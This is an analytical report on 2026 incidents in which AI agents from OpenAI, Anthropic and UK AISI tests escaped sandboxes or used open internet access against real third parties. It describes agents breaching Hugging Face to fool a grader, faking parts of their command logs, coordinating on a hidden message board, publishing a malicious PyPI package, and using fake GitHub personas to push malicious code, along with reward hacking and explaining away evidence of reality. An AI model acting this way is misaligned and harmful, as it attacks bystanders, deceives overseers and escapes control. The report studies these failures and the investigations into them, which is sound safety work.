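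OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. Nobody can fix a flaw before someone discovers it, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had found at least one in this server. It fixed that flaw and put the rebuilt server back in the same position, where one more unknown flaw would let agents reach the internet.

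OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alert would have helped only if responders had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

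OpenAI missed the warnings partly because of poor communication. The people who noticed forbidden internet access in late May were not the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it has since reorganised its incident response.

Some of the weaknesses were at Hugging Face, whose software would run code hidden in an uploaded dataset. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more serious for defenders. Agents can try many more routes than a human attacker and replace a failed route almost at once.

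### The alignment diagnosis

OpenAI also describes the incident as misaligned behaviour, and its explanation begins with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the model gets a high score by cheating and nobody notices, training strengthens the cheating.

OpenAI found examples when it reviewed its records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, reached the hidden original and copied it into its submission. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a positive reward.

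Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack. OpenAI also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

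These findings make it plausible that training encouraged the behaviour seen in July, but they do not show how much difference it made. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". A stronger test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and compare the two.

The weaknesses in the environment may also have affected the model's training. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. If breaking out helped agents complete their tasks during that period, training would have reinforced it. Closing the gap in May might therefore have blocked one route out and also produced a model less inclined to look for another.

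The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Others refused to take part. One agent proposed to the group that they email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agents evidently had some limits but applied them inconsistently, since the agent that cast the veto was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first used a malicious dataset against the company.

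In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but the elements of that combination do not seem so rare. In May, agents working on ordinary training tasks had already tried to break through the mirror and started a message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misconduct by major developers' agents, including escapes from tests and fabricated results.

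### The 198 unsolved tasks

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, and the 700 solved tasks made up the other 7 per cent. That is about 0.47 percentage points per unsolved task and 0.01 per solved task, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Because OpenAI rounded the 93 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Even if the agents discussed every unsolved task, they discussed only about 15 of the solved ones.

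This is good evidence that the choice of tasks mattered. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. Combining unsolvable tasks with very long runs and no accepted way to give up puts strong pressure on agents to look for another route. Testers could reduce that pressure by removing broken tasks, limiting the time spent on them or crediting agents that correctly report a task as impossible.

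The 47-fold difference does not prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, because part of it may reflect how long the agents ran. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while one that is stuck keeps running and has more time to come across the board.

The unsolved tasks are also not necessarily the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete using the intended vulnerability. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the number OpenAI's models had never solved. If the estimate is right, models must have got correct answers to some of these tasks another way. This could easily have happened, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer and not how the agent found it.

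An unsolved task was not enough to make an agent join the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents in total used the board, so at least seven in ten of those 4,400 would never have joined.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the test or the model was at fault. Tasks outside a laboratory are sometimes impossible too, and users need an agent that will tell them so. The unsolved tasks help explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why so many of them were willing to attack a third party to do it.

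### What the METR and Redwood review adds

Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They agree with OpenAI on the main points, which are that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model and 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol, and that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

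The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader worked, so that they could fool it. They had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had read the public ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Early accounts gave a different motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal test solutions, and OpenAI wrote the same in July.

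The reviewers examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified their motives, and the reviewers did not have time to check the classifications closely. Even so, OpenAI also said in its August post that most of the agents already had the flag. Hugging Face had drawn its conclusion from the agents' commands, without access to most of their reasoning.

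The attack gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

The agents' motive affects what kind of failure this was. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. The motive also brings the case closer to deliberate deception, which would count as a security matter under Karanikas's outcome criterion. But the agents wanted to deceive an automated grader, and the reviewers found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to evade people.

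The agents' efforts to fool the grader also affected the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own commands. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the two statements may refer to different logs. Every fake the reviewers found was a small, obvious test. Even so, transcripts are the main evidence of why an agent acted, and some of the agents under investigation had learned to alter them. Keeping logs out of an intruder's reach is a standard task in security engineering, and alignment researchers depended on it here too.

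The review is clearer than OpenAI's report about what the agents knew. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that tried. There is a separate dispute about whether the agents were in some sense following their instructions.

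The review was only partly independent. OpenAI paid no fee, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits, agreed the scope in advance and could remove non-public information. The reviewers say that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that wanting to keep companies open to future investigations influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their picture of the agents too charitable.

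The review did not cover some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's explanation of the training causes therefore rests on its own analysis. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

### The July repair as an accidental test

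OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July came close to an unplanned remainder test. The company fixed the flaw it knew about, withdrew the shared password and erased the message board, but it kept using the same research model. The agents still tended to look for a way out, and within about three days they had got back onto the internet and rebuilt the board by a different method.

A properly sealed environment might have prevented the harm to Hugging Face, so someone could argue that the incident was purely a security failure and the repair was incomplete. But the agents would still have been trying to get out. Researchers similarly told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

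The evidence on the other half of the test is thinner, because nobody has put a retrained model into the original, faulty environment. The closest experiment came after the incident, when OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products and measured how often they tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on the setting, and clearer instructions might have prevented much of it.

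The flaws in the software would have existed even if the models had behaved better. According to Willison, JFrog credited OpenAI staff in its release notes with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Human attackers could also exploit these vulnerabilities until JFrog's customers install the fixes.

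## Why did Anthropic first call its incidents operational failures and later misalignment?

It was natural to blame the environment first, because Anthropic's models only had to use a connection that somebody had left open, while OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to a test.) On 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. On 9 September, in an assessment that added a fourth incident, it concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

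In those six weeks, Anthropic learned more about why the models had acted as they did in the first three incidents, but fairly little about what they had done. It investigated the reasons by rerunning the models and changing what they saw, and it stopped accepting their statements about what they believed.

### The four incidents

Irregular built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. All four prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on the search for the flag.

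Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. In four runs it got stuck, searched more widely, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's systems. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded every user's email address and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed there. The model decided to publish a malicious one under the name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to register, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried to find money to pay for a number, then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic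 believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that ran it.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

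The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made its own target unreachable by mistake and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag, took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the first three incidents within a day. An AI agent searched the 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, and the January attack was among them.

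Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Relying on one Claude model to judge the work of others is a weakness. But the search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which a separate Claude-based monitor would probably have missed because that monitor treated the model's statements that nothing was real as true.

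### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic argued that the models had acted on false information. The prompt had said they had no internet access, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. The models had also been told to attack. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and it considered their belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable.

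The same post included evidence that fits this explanation poorly. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' identities, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic acknowledged that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

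Anthropic also found some reassurance in how the oldest and newest models differed. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, had continued after recognising that its target was real, while the internal research model, the newest, had stopped. The company warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

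Anthropic apparently made a similar case to legislators. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about Anthropic's letter to Congress. According to Calvin, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in the letter, and later backed away from this claim. The quoted phrase covers only a model's goals. Even in September, Anthropic did not find that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task, but a model can pursue the goal its users set and still be misaligned in how it treats bystanders.

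### The August position

By the end of August, Anthropic thought the models might have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, which it called motivated reasoning. It also thought they had been willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task, which it called recklessness.

These findings were preliminary, and Anthropic changed its classification before it had answered the main questions about what the models believed: how far they had worked out that the internet was real, and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. It still held that the false statement in the prompt and the fictional company's name had contributed.

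### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it reasonably believed that nothing around it was real, it should have had decent grounds for that belief and become more careful as those grounds weakened. Anthropic's experiments tested both predictions.

To examine the model's grounds for believing it was in a simulation, Anthropic took the outputs the model received during the incident and showed each one to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent of the evidence as real. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27 per cent.

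Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs. The gap alone does not prove bias, because the fresh copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. That prompt gives a model some reason to expect a convincing fake.

But that reason should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation, and each sign it meets is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real. In practice, the signs are not fully independent, since a good simulation would fake many of them together. But Mythos 5 had many chances to meet such signs, because it took more than 1,800 actions, nearly all after reaching the internet.

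The model's doubts about whether it was in a simulation shrank over that time. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers shortly after it had settled on the malicious package, about 15 per cent by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. Part of the later decline may come from compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long transcript, because a summary could state as fact that the environment was simulated. But most of the decline came well before the first compaction.

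The answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it gave a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was proceeding, although it had learned nothing new.

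### Rerunning Mythos 5 with altered evidence

To test whether the belief affected what Mythos 5 did, researchers went back to a point in the transcript, edited the output the model had just received and let it continue. They repeated this many times and compared how often the model went ahead. They did this at one point where the model was still exploring its surroundings and at another, action 67, where it was about to commit to the malicious package.

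At action 67, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns whether the added signs suggested a real internet or a fake one. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

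This is a serious problem for the July explanation, which implies that a model with stronger doubts should attack less often. It is not conclusive, because a model can write that a target may be real without believing that it is. After these reruns, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they might in 17 per cent of the reruns with signs of a real internet and 10 per cent of those without added signs, a difference within the margin of error. The edits may therefore have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

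When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have continued unless somebody proved that the target was real. A careful person would instead hold off while there was a serious chance of harming strangers. Recklessness is therefore a separate fault from biased reasoning, because a model that correctly estimates a 10 per cent chance of attacking a real company is still reckless if it goes ahead.

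The researchers also found that Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it had started. They inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This "momentum" may explain some of the bias without any deception, since each step the model took in the supposed simulation made it more likely to take another.

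### How the other models differed

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. It also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. It thought the most likely explanation was that the exercise's organisers had made an arrangement with a real company.

The reruns support the view that permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model acted against the company's systems in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference, as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

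But Opus 4.7's reasoning addressed whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When researchers asked exactly who had authorised it to attack a real company's live system, the model answered every time that nobody had.

These results changed which model looked worst. In July, it had been Opus 4.7, because it knew that its target was real and carried on. In September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had explained away evidence that its target was real and kept going as that evidence became stronger.

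The internal research model also looked worse than it had in July. It had spent about 50,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) investigating whether the internet was real before deciding that the internet it saw was a sealed replica. But fresh copies of the model judged that 66 per cent of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had judged that only 31 per cent did. When researchers asked about this, it always admitted at least some bias.

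In July, Anthropic was encouraged that this model had stopped by itself. But when researchers reran it from the point where it stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

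Another experiment with this model suggests that the test's design mattered too. When researchers gave the model an approved way to quit without penalty if the environment had broken, it quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, and many of OpenAI's stuck agents had no accepted way to quit either.

| Model | How it described its target | What made it hold back in reruns | What had little or no effect |
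|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice or instruction that access was not permitted | Further evidence that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An outright statement that the host was live; a reminder of the scope just before it acted | Signs that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company | Inserted reasoning that the target was real; an approved way to quit | The real company's name, in most reruns |
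| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | No reruns | No reruns |

Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely. The model never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned whether it had permission, and it raised the possibility of attacking an unrelated party in only about 1 per cent of its reasoning. Anthropic is less worried about this case, mostly because the model kept trying to quit.

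### Evidence from inside the models

The experiments so far relied on what the models wrote and did, but Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. One tool turns that activity into written explanations. The explanations contained signs that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) where Mythos 5 had explicitly called it simulated. Another tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. It registered words of doubt such as "perhaps" slightly more often than in comparable text (11.6 against 8.2 per cent), although the model had written nothing hesitant.

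If these readings are right, Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not express. But the first tool can produce false explanations, and the second produces only scores for single words. Some results also have an innocent interpretation. For example, the first tool reported that the model was "building a justification for continuing", but this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that nothing was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive, and it found no sign that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest.

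### The simulated replication

The reruns began from transcripts in which a model had already begun a course of action. To see how often models would behave this way from the start, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor controlled the simulated environment. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, publishing a malicious package or breaking into an outside organisation.

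Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, which Anthropic correctly presented as an improvement on Mythos 5. But the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates still, at 21 and 22 per cent, though the rate for Opus 4.8 was 39 per cent. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the figures do not show steady progress from one generation to the next.

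The rates probably overstate how often the models would do harm in a fixed environment, because the auditor tried to draw out misconduct. Anthropic also does not know how often real users create the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission.

A deeper problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly said that the environment was fake in some respect. Mythos 5 usually treated everything as simulated, but in 24 per cent of its harmful runs it took the infrastructure to be real and the people to be bots or actors. The replication cannot show whether a model correctly identifies simulations and attacks pretend targets, which may be harmless, or calls any inconvenient situation a simulation, which is dangerous. The original incident, however, shows that Mythos 5 could claim a situation was fake when it was real.

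Anthropic also tested whether models would try to get past a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that it was reckless outside hacking exercises too.

The result for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic later ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives lower figures from a November test called Siren, with misuse in 25.8 per cent of scenarios for Mythos 5 and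 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than Mythos 5 in both tests, but none of these percentages reliably estimates what would happen outside a test. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

### What justified the change

In September, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It published the July post six days after identifying them, which left little time for experiments.

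The July argument, however, required more than a sincere belief by Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation. The belief also had to be reasonable, and it had to be the reason the model attacked. The evidence that Mythos 5 was insincere is thin, consisting mainly of contradictory answers, the private-note effect and the interpretability results. The evidence that its belief was unreasonable is much stronger, because its doubts about it faded even as signs of a real internet multiplied. The reruns also provide fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that the belief did not decide its actions. Anthropic can therefore call the behaviour misaligned without proving that the model lied.

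Anthropic's description also changed partly because its standard did. In July, it emphasised that no model had pursued a goal of its own. By September, it was also asking how carefully the models had pursued the goal they had. Anthropic did not need new experiments to see misalignment by that standard, because the July post already contained good evidence of it in Opus 4.7, which had knowingly attacked a real company's systems without checking whether it was allowed to.

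If a model's statements do not prove its beliefs, that applies to reassuring statements as well as suspicious ones. Anthropic's milder verdict on Opus 4.7 relies partly on the model's statement that it thought it had permission. The verdict is defensible because the reruns provide a separate check, in which Opus 4.7 mostly held back when it saw that it lacked permission. The September assessment still depends heavily on what models say about themselves. Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than the reruns or the interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with those kinds of self-report.

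Anthropic kept its operational diagnosis and still calls the configuration error the proximate cause. It also says that the models never tried to hide what they had done, and that the incidents were severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. It could not identify a single cause in training.

### METR's review

Anthropic is judging its own models. Its September findings are less flattering than July's, which makes them somewhat more credible, but the company still has an interest in concluding that the problem is familiar and that newer models are better.

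METR is supposed to provide an outside check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that the two organisations can extend. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

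METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from that report and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

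METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment. If Anthropic had similar redaction rights over the incident review, METR might be able to publish its conclusions but not the transcripts or training details that support them.

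Outsiders have confirmed some facts about what the models did. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents correctly identified the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Such traces can show what a model did to other people's systems, but they reveal little about why it did so. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check how the model reasoned about the evidence, but it has not released the transcripts of the other three incidents.

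## What does the UK institute's case show, where internet access was allowed?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI could not point to an unintended feature of its test environment, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents did not have to get past any barrier to attack a stranger.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 actions occurred in a single long run.

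### The attack on an open-source project

Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods in that run and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub and looked for a project to tamper with. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model chose one because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

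The agent opened accounts under false names, submitted malicious code that looked like a bug fix and wrote to the maintainer urging them to accept it. When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an honest mistake, said it had fixed the problem and submitted a new version. One of its invented people claimed to have checked the code and found it clean. Another thanked the first for the independent check, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

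The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 showed better judgement at first. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model ruling out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. At times it accepted that the website was real but still treated the developers as characters in the exercise, whereas in Anthropic's package incident it had dismissed the whole internet as a simulation.

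GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run. It opened accounts with six outside internet services and used them to put its attack tools online.

### How often each model went out of scope

The published counts list 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its runs. Together with GPT-5.6 Sol's one out-of-scope run, this matches AISI's total of ten if both organisations counted in the same way. On that assumption, the rate was 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not go out of scope in any of their combined 44 runs.

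The gap between the two models is probably not just luck. If they were equally likely to go out of scope and every run were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifty. The size of the gap is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their out-of-scope rates are about 10 to 36 per cent for Mythos 5 and almost zero to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate would have doubled with one more out-of-scope run.

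The runs were not really independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The two ranges may also have differed in difficulty, and some runs had faulty instructions, so a model that got more runs on the harder range or with faulty instructions would look worse.

The clean records of the other five models are even weaker evidence. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had roughly nine. A model as prone to such behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

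### The institute's own explanation

AISI attributes much of the behaviour to the agents' persistence in looking for ways to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Mistakes in the task made this worse. In some runs, the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. AISI believes that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and OpenAI's experience with unsolved tasks supports this view. But AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

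AISI also blames the combination of open internet access and poor monitoring. It did not expect agents to use the connection against people. The alert came only because the agent used an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that attacked the same people over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

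Finally, nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people or use the open internet against outsiders. Such an instruction might have helped, but there is reason to doubt it, because in the seven runs on the forbidden route the agent tried to break an explicit restriction.

All this stemmed from AISI's outdated judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. A setting can become dangerous without anyone changing it. A model that gives up after an hour or cannot open an account on a website is unlikely to run a deception lasting a day and a half, even with open internet access. Those limits had acted as a safeguard, which disappeared as the models improved.

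Obsolete asks why AISI was running these tests without better monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure had shown that agents would attack a real organisation to pass a test, although OpenAI's case involved an escape and AISI's did not. Four days is not long to redesign an evaluation, but pausing the runs would have been much quicker. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after the disclosure. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

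### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person

On 23 October, AISI published a study of the model's part in the incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises experiments that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

The researchers took a compaction summary of the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. The summary called the developers "personas", so they first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the live internet, that the attack would affect real people and that the developers were outside the exercise's authorised targets.

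From there, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

Once about four of the clarifications were in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

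The researchers then added a section ordering the model not to attack the developers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It is worrying that a model would ignore such a plain order at all, but the order worked far better than the model's knowledge that it would harm a stranger.

This experiment was a hard test because it put the model in the middle of an attack. Even after the edits, the summary contained a ranked list of next steps that included the malicious code, so to stop the attack, the model had to abandon what looked like its own plan. Anthropic's earlier reruns had found a similar tendency to continue. The design probably makes the attack rate higher than it would be for a model starting from scratch, but it resembles the situation in the real incident.

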